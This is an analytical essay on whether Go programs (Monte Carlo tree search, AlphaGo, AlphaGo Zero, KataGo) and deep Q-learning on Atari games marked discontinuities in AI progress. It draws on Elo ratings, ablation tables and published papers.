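AI Impacts' formula gives a rough estimate of the possible discontinuity. MoGo's 2 kyu in 2007 was four ranks above the older programs' 6 kyu, or four years of progress at one rank per year. The discontinuity is then three years if the older programs had only just reached 6 kyu in 2006, and zero if they had been stuck there since 2003. At the Ing Cup's slower average of six stones in the nine years to 2000, the figures are five years and two years.

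From 2007 to March 2012, the best rank rose seven levels, from 2 kyu to 6 dan. The handicap record fell from nine stones to four in just over three and a half years. Both are gains of about 1.4 stones per year, moderately faster than Grace's average. On the full board, programs therefore jumped ahead by at most a few years' worth of progress in 2006 and 2007, then improved faster than before until 2012, when they were about five years ahead of the old trend.

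This gradual rise is compatible with the sudden one on the small board. On the full board, each playout takes longer and the program has more moves to compare, so computers in 2007 had much less power than the method could use. Matches between two copies of MoGo, one with twice as many playouts as the other, support this explanation. The table lists the win rates reported by Couëtoux and colleagues and adds the equivalent gain in Elo points.

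| Playouts of the weaker copy | Stronger copy's wins, 9×9 | Elo gain | Stronger copy's wins, 19×19 | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

At 16,000 playouts, doubling the number of playouts still added twice as much strength on the full board as on the small one. Faster computers could therefore keep raising full-board strength for years after the idea appeared. The gains may be smaller against other opponents, since the two copies share the same weaknesses. Grace estimates that better hardware accounts for around half of all progress in Go.

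The last row shows that by 256,000 playouts, the gain per doubling on the full board had fallen from 392 points to 60. A program already using that much compute needed better playouts or better knowledge to improve much further.

### Learned patterns and parallel search

The 2007 version of Crazy Stone learned its Go knowledge from expert games. Coulom treated every expert move as a contest in which the pattern of stones around the chosen point beat the patterns around all the other legal points. This gave each pattern an Elo rating. In the playouts, the program chose moves with probabilities that matched the strength of their patterns. In the tree, it ranked moves using a larger set of 17,000 patterns, so the search began with a few promising moves and added others as visits accumulated.

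Better playout moves did not always make a better program. If the playout rules are too predictable, they repeat the same mistake, and averaging can't remove it. Balancing Black's errors against White's matters more than improving individual moves. Erica, the program that won the full-board Go tournament at the 2010 Computer Olympiad, used playouts tuned to balance these errors by comparing their average results with those of a deeper search.

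The gains from such refinements varied. MoGo's developers added patterns from expert games, more varied playouts and a rule for killing certain groups. When each program used 100,000 playouts, the improved version won 55% of 9×9 games and 53% of 19×19 games against the 2007 version, gains of only about 35 and 20 Elo points. Zen seems to have gained much more from its more elaborate playouts, which contained a lot of Go knowledge.

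Many processors can run playouts in parallel, but this is less effective than running the same number in sequence on one fast processor. The tree grows well because each playout builds on earlier results, and simultaneous playouts can't use each other's. If all the playouts ran at once, no tree would form and the method would reduce to plain averaging. Programs lessen the waste by provisionally counting each unfinished playout as a loss, which steers other processors toward different moves. In a cluster, where sharing memory is too slow, MoGo grew a separate tree on each machine and exchanged the main statistics about three times a second. It ran on 800 processors of a Dutch supercomputer when it beat Zhou Junxun with seven handicap stones in 2009.

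### The slowdown after 2012

Some weaknesses did not go away with more compute. In a capturing race, two groups surround each other and the one with more liberties usually wins. A person can count the liberties on each side, but a program may treat every order of filling them as a different line of play, and eight liberties can be filled in 40,320 orders. The tree then stays shallow, and the program has to judge the race from playouts that contain many blunders. Two such fights at once are harder still, and Huang and Müller list several simultaneous fights among the well-known weaknesses of these programs in *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go*.

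Averaging also makes threats look too attractive. If a threat has one good answer and a hundred bad ones, the playouts with bad answers raise its win rate. Programs therefore tended to make threats early that a strong player would have saved for a later fight.

Progress on the full board slowed after Zen's four-stone win in March 2012. The record was still four stones a year later, and Zen was still at 6 dan in November 2013. KGS ranks may understate progress at this level, since Couëtoux and colleagues describe 6 dan as the highest normal amateur rank, but they also put the gap to the top professionals at about four stones. *Computer Go Adventures* describes a later conference event where Zen played three professionals with a four-stone handicap and an amateur on even terms, and won only one of the four games. Zen also won the annual championship for programs on KGS every year from 2011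 to 2015, according to *Computer Go Tournaments on KGS*. At the earlier rate of 1.4 stones per year, programs would have closed a four-stone gap by early 2015.

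## Was AlphaGo a second jump, and what caused it?

AlphaGo ended the slowdown in October 2015, when it beat a professional, the European champion Fan Hui, in five games on the full board without a handicap. DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought the year before, built it by adding neural networks to Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo was a clear jump of four or five ranks from the flat years after 2012, but its strength was roughly what Go programs would have reached by then if they had kept improving at the rate they did between 2007 and 2012.

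### Networks that predict the next move

In December 2014, two groups independently reported deep convolutional networks that predict where an expert would play in a given Go position. Such a network treats the board as a 19×19 picture and gives each point a probability. To play a game, it picks the most probable move without looking ahead.

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, trained an eight-layer network for four days on one GPU. It predicted 44.4% of the moves in games from KGS, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier method. It beat GNU Go in more than 85% of games and Fuego in about one in eight, and they estimated its strength at 4 to 5 kyu. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used 50 GPUs and a twelve-layer network to predict 55.2% of moves. Huang, a 6-dan amateur,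 scored 52% on a sample of the same positions.

Networks of different sizes show how sharply playing strength depended on accuracy:

| Network | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% |

Ilya Sutskever and Vinod Nair had already trained a small neural network to predict expert moves in 2008, but its 34.6% accuracy was too low for reasonable play. Like Monte Carlo tree search, move prediction became useful only with enough compute.

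The networks were still much weaker than the best programs. The twelve-layer network won 47% of its games against Pachi, a free tree-search program, when Pachi ran 10,000 playouts per move, and 11% when it ran 100,000. Clark and Storkey proposed letting a network suggest moves to a tree search, and Maddison and colleagues tried it. With 100,000 playouts per move, the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games.

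Facebook was working on the same idea. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained a network to predict the next three moves instead of one. Its accuracy was only about two percentage points higher than that of DeepMind's network, but it won 73% of games against Pachi with 100,000 playouts. On KGS it held 3 dan without search and 5 dan with tree search, which Tian and Zhu considered level with Zen and Crazy Stone.

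### How AlphaGo joined the networks to the search

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe three stages of training, all on 50 GPUs:

1. **Imitation.** A policy network learned to predict human moves from about 30 million KGS positions. This took three weeks and reached 57.0% accuracy.
2. **Self-play.** A copy of it played against its own earlier versions for a day, and training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.
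3. **Evaluation.** A value network spent a week learning to predict the winner from a single position.

The value network gave Go programs a fast and fairly reliable score for an unfinished position, which they had always lacked. DeepMind's first attempt, trained on complete human games, failed because the network memorised the results. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. The team then had the self-play network generate 30 million new games and used one position from each, which cut the average squared error on unseen positions from 0.37 to 0.234.

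The search follows the four steps of Monte Carlo tree search with two changes. In the selection step, the score of a move is now

$$\text{average value} + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and $c$, $N$ and $n$ mean the same as in UCT. AlphaGo used $c = 5$. After 100 visits, an untried move with a probability of 0.4 has a bonus of 20, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a bonus of 0.5. The likelier move keeps the larger bonus until the search has tried it 39 times, so the search spends little effort on moves that a human expert would ignore.

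The other change is that AlphaGo scores a new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast playout. The search worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues suspect that human moves cover several promising options, whereas self-play training settles on one.

### What each part contributed

In a tournament at five seconds per move, the single-machine version of AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

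| Program | Processors | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, distributed | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | none | 1929 |
| Zen | 8 | none | 1888 |
| Pachi | 16 | none | 1298 |
| GNU Go | 1 | none | 431 |

The distributed version of AlphaGo beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, but he won two of five informal games played with less thinking time, so the 5–0 score overstates the gap between them. In March 2016, a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1, according to a University of Alberta timeline.

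DeepMind also removed parts of the single-machine version and measured it again:

| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| no | yes | no | 1655 |
| no | no | yes | 1457 |
| yes (no search) | no | no | 1517 |

With playouts alone, AlphaGo was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone, so its lead did not come from being a better program of the old kind. Adding the policy network first gained 959 points, and then adding the value network gained another 474. When the value network was added first, it gained 620 points and the policy network then gained 813. Averaged over both orders, the policy network accounts for about 60% of the improvement and the value network for about 40%.

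AlphaGo without its value network had essentially the design that was public in December 2014. This version was rated 487 points above Crazy Stone, about half the full program's lead. Tian and Zhu's program had a similar design but only matched the older programs, which suggests that DeepMind's engineering and hardware also mattered.

Extra hardware helped most when AlphaGo had little of it. In a separate test at two seconds per move, AlphaGo was rated 2181 with one GPU, 2738 with two and 2890 with eight. The version with 280 GPUs and 1,920 processors was rated only 278 points higher than the one with eight GPUs.

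### Learning without human games

The next versions improved even faster. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two networks with one that outputs both move probabilities $p$ and a predicted result $v$, and dropped the playouts. The program plays itself, searching before every move. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, its visit counts, converted into probabilities $\pi$, give the network something to imitate. Training minimises

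$$(z - v)^2 - \pi \cdot \log p$$

plus a small penalty on large weights, where $z$ is the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better training data.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while its opponent used 48. Two changes to the network accounted for much of the gain. Residual layers, which come from image recognition and let signals skip ahead, added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks added about another 600. These two gains together roughly equal the distributed AlphaGo's original lead over Crazy Stone.

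A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5185. Without any search, its network reached 3055, close to the 3144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten Fan Hui while running on a cluster. AlphaZero then applied the same method to chess and shogi as well as Go.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

AlphaGo became a test case in a 2021 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo broke the trend in Go performance with very little new technology. He said its technical precursors were easy to find but "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability". Christiano thought Yudkowsky was greatly overestimating the break, at least for AlphaZero. He would plot Elo ratings against research spending as well as time, and he expected rapid gains when a large team enters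 a field where individual programmers had done most of the work.

The ratings allow a rough check, since Silver and colleagues equate 230 Elo points with one amateur rank. The table shows ranks above Crazy Stone's rating of 1929 and time since March 2012, when Zen first reached the 6 dan that both programs still held in 2015. The earlier rate of progress is either Grace's long-run average of one rank per year or the 1.4 ranks per year from 2007 to 2012.

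| Version | Ranks gained | Discontinuity at 1 rank a year | Discontinuity at 1.4 ranks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, one machine, October 2015 | 4.2 | 0.6 years | −0.6 years |
| AlphaGo, distributed, October 2015 | 5.3 | 1.7 years | 0.2 years |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 7.9 | 3.9 years | 1.6 years |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 14.2 | 8.6 years | 4.5 years |

The first AlphaGo mostly made up for the period from 2012 to 2015, when the best rank did not change. Compared with those years alone, it looks like an enormous break. The evidence for a break above the longer trend comes from the two years after the first AlphaGo. Those later figures are less reliable because many of the games were between related programs, which can exaggerate differences, and because amateur ranks have no real meaning so far above the best humans.

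Forecasts made at the time are consistent with this. Brundage notes in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which was about one year too early. Coulom, who relied on judgement and had watched progress stall, expected it to take another decade.

Yudkowsky is largely right about the technology. Convolutional networks, tree search and self-play were all old, and the main novelty was a value network good enough to be useful. He is less right about precursors. Programs that chose moves with a network alone improved rapidly but visibly, from 4 or 5 kyu in December 2014 to 3 dan about a year later. They were still weaker than the best programs, so their progress never showed in the record of the best programs' strength.

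Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argued that one should adjust for hardware, data and effort before calling AlphaGo a breakthrough. The hardware adjustment is smaller than he suggested. Moving from one machine to a cluster added only 250 of the 1,211 rating points between Crazy Stone and the distributed AlphaGo. He called the one-GPU version only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone, but it was rated about 250 points higher, which implies an expected score of 81%, and it had less time per move. He also wrote that AlphaGo without tree search outperformed every earlier program, but its rating of 1517 was well below those of Crazy Stone and Zen.

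Older programs could not have caught up by using more computers, either. MoGo gained 60 points from its last measured doubling of playouts. At that rate, Crazy Stone would have needed 16 doublings, or about 65,000 times the compute, to match the single-machine version of AlphaGo. The estimate is crude, but no plausible correction brings it near the difference in hardware. AlphaGo's networks did need GPUs, though, and DeepMind trained them on 50 GPUs for about a month. Data explains little of the gain, since other groups trained on the same kinds of game records, including some from KGS, which DeepMind also used.

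The adjustment for effort holds up best. Brundage estimates that DeepMind's team had 15 to 20 people, when one or two was normal for a Go program. If ten times as many people made ten times as much progress, a year of their work would equal ten years at the old rate. The first AlphaGo gained about half that much, so the added effort could account for the whole gain even with sharply diminishing returns. This supports Christiano only weakly, because he gave no spending figures and said he did not know in much detail what had happened in board games. Even if his explanation is right, anyone who watches only the ratings and has no warning that a large team is about to start work would still see a jump.

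### KataGo and the cost of training

AlphaZero's training for Go took about 41 TPU-years, and ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of the method, took 74 GPU-years. David Wu's program KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), surpassed ELF's strength with 1.4 GPU-years, using fewer than 30 GPUs for 19 days. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 50 over ELF, or nearly three years of growth in training compute at 4.1-fold per year.

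He removed one improvement at a time in shorter runs and measured how much longer training then took to reach the same strength:

| Improvement | Saving |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point | 1.65× |
| Giving the network information about the whole board at once | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs, such as liberties | 1.55× |
| Searching most moves briefly and a quarter of them thoroughly | 1.37× |
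| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Exploring unlikely moves without learning to imitate the bad ones | 1.25× |

Predicting ownership helps because a win or loss does not show which part of the board the network misjudged. Brief searches help because the program can finish more games, and each game provides only one result to learn from. The idea of predicting the opponent's reply came from Tian and Zhu's program.

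Each refinement contributes less than a factor of two, and together they multiply to about 9. Wu thinks this understates their effect, since the benefit of several was still growing when the short runs ended, and he attributes some of the remaining difference to implementation. With these refinements, people with a single GPU could train a strong amateur-level program from scratch in days.

### Crossing the human range, and after

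Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to the top. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the start to before 1987 and the end to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. The last stretch, from strong amateur level to the top, took about five years, and AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Ke Jie were only 19 months apart.

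Since late 2020, volunteers have lent their computers to a public training run that has made KataGo considerably stronger. Professionals now study with such programs, and in ordinary play no human is a match for them. But in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, and it won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat KataGo failed to detect. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games in 2023 without computer help during play. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, but a 2024 follow-up study found that newly trained attackers could still beat the updated versions in most games.

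## How did deep Q-learning learn Atari games, and how large was the advance?

In December 2013, almost two years before AlphaGo's first match, DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. Its method, deep Q-learning, combined a convolutional network with a reinforcement-learning rule more than twenty years old. On the seven games DeepMind tried, the median score of learning programs rose from 16% of a human expert's level to 53%. This was a jump for learning programs, but it is very uncertain how many years of earlier progress it equalled, because the benchmark was about 18 months old and few people had worked on it.

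### The Arcade Learning Environment

The Atari 2600 is a games console from 1977 with 128 bytes of working memory. Its screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and its joystick and single button allow 18 actions. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced free software that runs the console's games on an ordinary computer and connects them to a learning program. The program receives the screen image, chooses an action and gets the change in score as its reward. Because commercial designers made the games for people, researchers could not shape the tasks to suit their methods.

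Earlier Atari research had mostly dealt with restricted versions of single games, such as Pitfall! and Frogger, sometimes with code written to recognise the game's objects. Bellemare and colleagues tuned their programs on five games and then tested them on 50 others. They used linear learners, which estimate how good an action is by adding up a weight for every feature present on the screen. People had to design the features. The simplest set divided the screen into 16 × 14 tiles and recorded which of 128 colours appeared in each tile, for a total of 28,672 yes-or-no features. The set that generally did best, BASS, used only eight colours but added every pair of features, such as "green in this tile and red in that one".

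The learners beat simple baselines, such as random play or repeating one action, on 40 of the 55 games, but many of their scores were still very low. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, random play scores about 1 point and the best linear learner averaged 5. A later version, which also learned which parts of the screen the player controls, reached 6.

UCT, the tree search from Go, did far better than the learning algorithms. On Seaquest, a submarine game, it scored 5,132, while the best of them scored 665. UCT could save the state of the game, try sequences of actions and go back, which a human player can't do. But it took about 15 seconds to choose each action, and an action lasted a twelfth of a second, so it played roughly 180 times slower than real time.

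### Scores relative to a human

A point in Breakout and a point in Seaquest are not comparable, so researchers rescale each game:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{program} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

In DeepMind's 2013 experiments, deep Q-learning scored 168 on Breakout, compared with 31 for the human expert, 6 for the best earlier learning method and 1.2 for random play. On a scale where random play is 0% and the human expert is 100%, deep Q-learning scored $100 \times (168 - 1.2)/(31 - 1.2)$, or 560%, and the best earlier method scored 16%.

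The result depends heavily on which human player is used for comparison. Bellemare and colleagues used a beginner who had never played an Atari 2600 game and averaged 156 points on Seaquest, while DeepMind's expert scored 28,010. Deep Q-learning's 1,705 points come to more than 3,000% on the beginner's scale but 6% on the expert's. Even the linear learner of 2012 was above 1,000% on the beginner's scale, so anyone using that scale would have concluded that computers had already mastered Seaquest.

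### How Q-learning works

For each situation $s$ and action $a$, Q-learning keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward the player can get by taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards. After every action, which brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, the program corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

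The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The discount $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The target is $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. If the reward is 1, the discount is 0.99 and the best value in the next situation is 5, the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$. With a learning rate of 0.1, an old estimate of 4 then rises to 4.195.

In this way the effect of a reward spreads backwards. The reward first raises the value of the situation just before it, and on later visits that higher value raises the value of the situation before that. The discount limits how far back the effect reaches. DeepMind's program made about 15 decisions per second, so with a discount of 0.99, a reward one minute away counts for only about a ten-thousandth of its size.

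The program also has to try actions that look bad, since its estimates may be wrong. DeepMind's version started by choosing every action at random, reduced the share of random actions to 10% over the first million frames, and kept it there.

When a table holds a separate estimate for every situation and action, the estimates converge to the correct values as long as the program keeps trying every action in every situation. An Atari game has too many possible screens for such a table, and a program will never see most of them. A neural network can replace the table because it gives similar values to similar screens. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the target.

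### Why neural networks made it unstable

In Q-learning the network helps to calculate its own targets, whereas a network learning to label photographs has fixed right answers. Errors in the network's values can therefore produce errors in the targets, which make the values worse. Suppose a network has a single weight $w$, and values one position at $w$ and the next at $2w$. Neither leads to any reward, so both values should be zero. If $w$ starts at 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the target for the first position is $0.99 \times 2 = 1.98$, and training raises $w$ towards it. But that also raises the value of the second position, so the target moves further away. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, and after 50 updates it is above 100.

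The estimates explode here because the program trains only on the first position. Suppose the game ends after the second position, so its target is zero. Each update on the second position would then multiply $w$ by 0.6, and alternating between the two positions would quickly shrink $w$ to zero, the correct answer.

Experience replay provides this kind of mixture. The program stores each step of play (the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation), keeps the latest million, and trains on random batches of 32. A million steps are about 18 hours of play. Long-Ji Lin had used the technique in the early 1990s. Random batches also separate consecutive screens, which are almost identical and would push the weights repeatedly in one direction if the program trained on them in order. The memory also preserves varied experience when the program's behaviour changes. If moving left started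 to look best, the program would mostly see the left side of the screen, but its memory would still contain play from before the change. Q-learning can use this older experience because its target assumes the best next action, whatever the program really did next.

In 2015 DeepMind added a second remedy, the target network, which is a copy of the main network used to calculate the targets. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) explains, the copy's weights stay fixed except when the program periodically overwrites them with the main network's current weights. In the one-weight example, the target would stay at 1.98 until the next overwrite, and $w$ would settle near that value instead of passing 100. After the overwrite, $w$ would start to climb again, so a target network slows this kind of growth without removing its cause. Neither remedy guarantees that training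 will converge.

### What was new in 2013

Reinforcement learning with a neural network had already had one famous success in TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's 1992 program that learned backgammon by playing against itself. *DQN and Atari Games* (Parr, 2025) recounts that TD-Gammon, with the raw board as input, matched Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert moves and played at an intermediate level. After Tesauro added carefully chosen features and let it play a million games, TD-Gammon was comparable to the best human players.

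Attempts to repeat the success in backgammon with chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers came to think backgammon was a special case. The dice force a program to explore, and they may make the values of neighbouring positions more alike. Theorists then showed that Q-learning with a nonlinear network could diverge. Most researchers went back to linear learners with hand-designed features, which is why the first Atari programs used them.

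In 2005 Martin Riedmiller introduced neural fitted Q iteration, a more stable method. It collects a set of experience, calculates all the targets, trains a network on them, and then repeats with new targets. Each round trains the network afresh on the whole dataset, and there may be hundreds of rounds, so the method is too slow for large networks. In 2010 Sascha Lange and Riedmiller applied it to camera images. They first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original, and then ran fitted Q iteration on those numbers. This worked for simple control tasks.

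An autoencoder learns to preserve whatever helps it reconstruct the image, so it may lose details that matter for the score, such as the ball in Breakout, which covers only a few pixels. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and five colleagues, including Riedmiller, dropped the separate compression step and used errors in predicted reward to train every layer, including those that process the image. They also replaced the rounds of retraining with small updates on batches from the replay memory, and the computation per update doesn't grow with the amount of experience. Convolutional networks, Q-learning and replay already existed, and the paper's contribution was to combine them in a way that trained stably at this scale.

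### Seven games in 2013

The network's input was the last four frames the program had received, converted to greyscale and reduced to 84 × 84 pixels. Four frames are enough to show which way a ball is moving. The network had two convolutional layers and then a layer of 256 units, all with ReLU, and it output one value for each possible action. It had about 680,000 weights, roughly 1% of AlexNet's 60 million. Mnih and colleagues ran the convolutions on AlexNet's GPU code and cropped the image to a square only because that code required it.

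The researchers trained a separate network for each game on 10 million frames, with the same design and almost the same settings. The program normally looked at every fourth frame, but it had to look more often in Space Invaders because the blinking lasers were invisible at that interval. So that one learning rate would work for every game, the researchers counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1 during training. As a result, training didn't distinguish small gains from large ones.

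| Game | Random play | Best earlier learner | Deep Q-learning | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |

Deep Q-learning outscored earlier learning methods on all seven Atari games, usually by a factor of two or more, and it outscored the human expert on three. On Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, it scored below 12% of the expert's score. Mnih and colleagues attributed this to these games requiring strategies that extend over long periods.

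"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" claimed the best result on six of the seven games it tested. The exception was Space Invaders, where another method, which evolved neural networks by trial and selection, found a fixed sequence of moves that scored 1,720 points. Deep Q-learning's best single game scored 1,075. The fixed sequence relied on the game unfolding the same way every time, and it would probably fail after a small disturbance.

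### Forty-nine games in 2015

The version that made deep Q-learning famous appeared in *Nature* in February 2015, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* by Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues. They added the target network, and they enlarged the main network to about 1.7 million weights with a third convolutional layer and wider layers. They also trained five times as long, for 50 million frames per game. Since the program received only every fourth frame, this meant 200 million frames of the game, or 38 days of continuous play. They chose the settings on five games and kept them for the other 44.

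This time the program was compared with a professional games tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes, without sound or pausing. Deep Q-learning scored higher than the best earlier learning programs on 43 of the 49 games. It passed 75% of the tester's score on 29, and "human-level" in the title refers to this threshold. The program had practised more than 450 times as long as the tester, so the result does not measure learning speed.

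The scores varied enormously between games. Papernotes' *Nature DQN* lists 1,708% for Boxing, 2.5% for the detective game Private Eye and zero for Montezuma's Revenge, a game of ladders, keys and traps. An average over all the games would mostly reflect a few results like the one for Boxing, so later work usually gives the median. In Breakout, the program learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball destroys many bricks by itself.

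Deep Q-learning fails at Montezuma's Revenge because the first reward comes only after a long series of correct moves. Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, attribute this to random exploration. If a reward required one particular sequence of ten actions, each chosen from 18, random play would find it once in 3.6 trillion attempts, and until then Q-learning would have no reward to spread back to earlier moves. They got substantially better results by starting the program at points that human players had reached. Bellemare and colleagues had already singled out this game in 2012 as far beyond their methods. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no agent succeeded across a set of 57 games until 2020.

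### What replay and the target network contributed

Mnih and colleagues also switched off the components of the 2015 program on five games. Brunskill (2022), in *Lecture 6*, a Stanford course, and Parr both reproduce the scores:

| Game | Neither | Target network only | Replay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 3 | 10 | 241 | 317 |
| Enduro | 29 | 142 | 831 | 1,006 |
| River Raid | 1,453 | 2,868 | 4,103 | 7,447 |
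| Seaquest | 276 | 1,003 | 823 | 2,894 |
| Space Invaders | 302 | 373 | 826 | 1,089 |

Without either technique, the network learned almost nothing on Breakout. Replay made the larger difference on four of the five games. It accounts for 87% of the combined gain on Breakout, 60% on River Raid and 47% on Seaquest, averaged over the two orders in which the techniques can be added. On Seaquest and River Raid, the combined gain was much larger than the sum of the gains from each technique alone.

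The network was just as necessary. When a single linear layer replaced it, the score on Breakout was 3, and the score on River Raid fell from 7,447 to 2,345. But that layer worked directly on the pixels, so the comparison doesn't show how well a linear learner would do with good features.

### A linear learner with better features

Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, tried to find out. They looked at what the structure of DeepMind's network made easy to represent, and built the same advantages into features for a linear learner in three steps:

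1. **Relative position.** The old features recorded colours at fixed places. The new ones recorded, for example, whether there was a yellow pixel three tiles below a red one anywhere on the screen.
2. **Movement.** They added the same comparisons between the current screen and the one five frames earlier.
3. **Objects.** They grouped neighbouring pixels of one colour into blobs and used the positions of the blobs.

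The first step alone turned a heavy defeat at Pong into a narrow win, with no more training than the linear learners of 2012 received. With all three steps and 200 million frames of training, the learner won by an average of 20 points out of a possible 21.

The linear learner was hard to compare with the 2015 program because DeepMind had trained only one network per game, while Liang and colleagues ran their learner 24 times. On average, 41% of these runs beat DeepMind's score, where two equally good methods would give about 50%. The median run passed 75% of the human score on 20 games and the best run did so on 34, compared with 29 for deep Q-learning. The median is the fairer measure of the linear learner, because the best of 24 runs includes a good deal of luck.

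DeepMind's figure of 29 also included some luck. Mnih and colleagues tested the network after every 4 million frames and reported the best result, so each score was the highest of about 50. A learner that collapsed late in training would still have had a high reported score. DeepMind's program was also told which joystick actions had any effect in each game and when it had lost a life, information that the earlier learners did not use. Liang and colleagues adopted the reduced set of actions for their comparison but left out the information about lives. They concluded that their learner was competitive with DeepMind's, though probably slightly worse overall.

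It also needed much less computation. On the same ordinary processor, it made between 56 and 300 decisions per second, while deep Q-learning made about five. At that speed, deep Q-learning would take almost four months to process 200 million frames, though a GPU cut this to about a week.

These results show that much of what the network learned was fairly simple, but not that researchers would have reached the same scores without the network. Liang and colleagues knew from DeepMind's work what to look for, and their features rely on the flat, bright colours of old video games. DeepMind's network could be designed without such knowledge of the graphics.

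### A network trained by tree search

The 2013 network design could also play much better than Q-learning had taught it to. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, Guo, Singh and colleagues used UCT to play each of the seven games 800 times, which took a few days per game. They then trained a network with the same layout as DeepMind's to pick the action UCT had chosen, using only the last four frames. It needed about a ten-thousandth of a second per action.

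A network trained only to imitate UCT makes mistakes UCT would not make, and so ends up in situations missing from its training data. In their best version, Guo and colleagues therefore let the partly trained network play some of the games and used UCT to determine which action it would have chosen in each situation. AlphaGo Zero later used a related idea, in which a search corrected the network's own play.

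The table below gives the results as human-normalised percentages, calculated from DeepMind's 2013 figures for random play and the human expert. The fourth column shows results for the linear learner by Liang and colleagues with all three kinds of features.

| Game | Best earlier learner | Deep Q-learning (2013) | Linear learner, new features | Network trained by UCT | UCT itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
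| Beam Rider | 20 | 53 | 22 | 71 | 97 |
| Breakout | 16 | 560 | 153 | 717 | 1,358 |
| Enduro | 43 | 128 | 70 | 163 | 214 |
| Pong | 20 | 232 | 233 | 226 | 238 |
| Q\*bert | 4 | 10 | 36 | 70 | 100 |
| Seaquest | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Space Invaders | 3 | 11 | 15 | 14 | 62 |
| **Median** | **16** | **53** | **36** | **71** | **100** |

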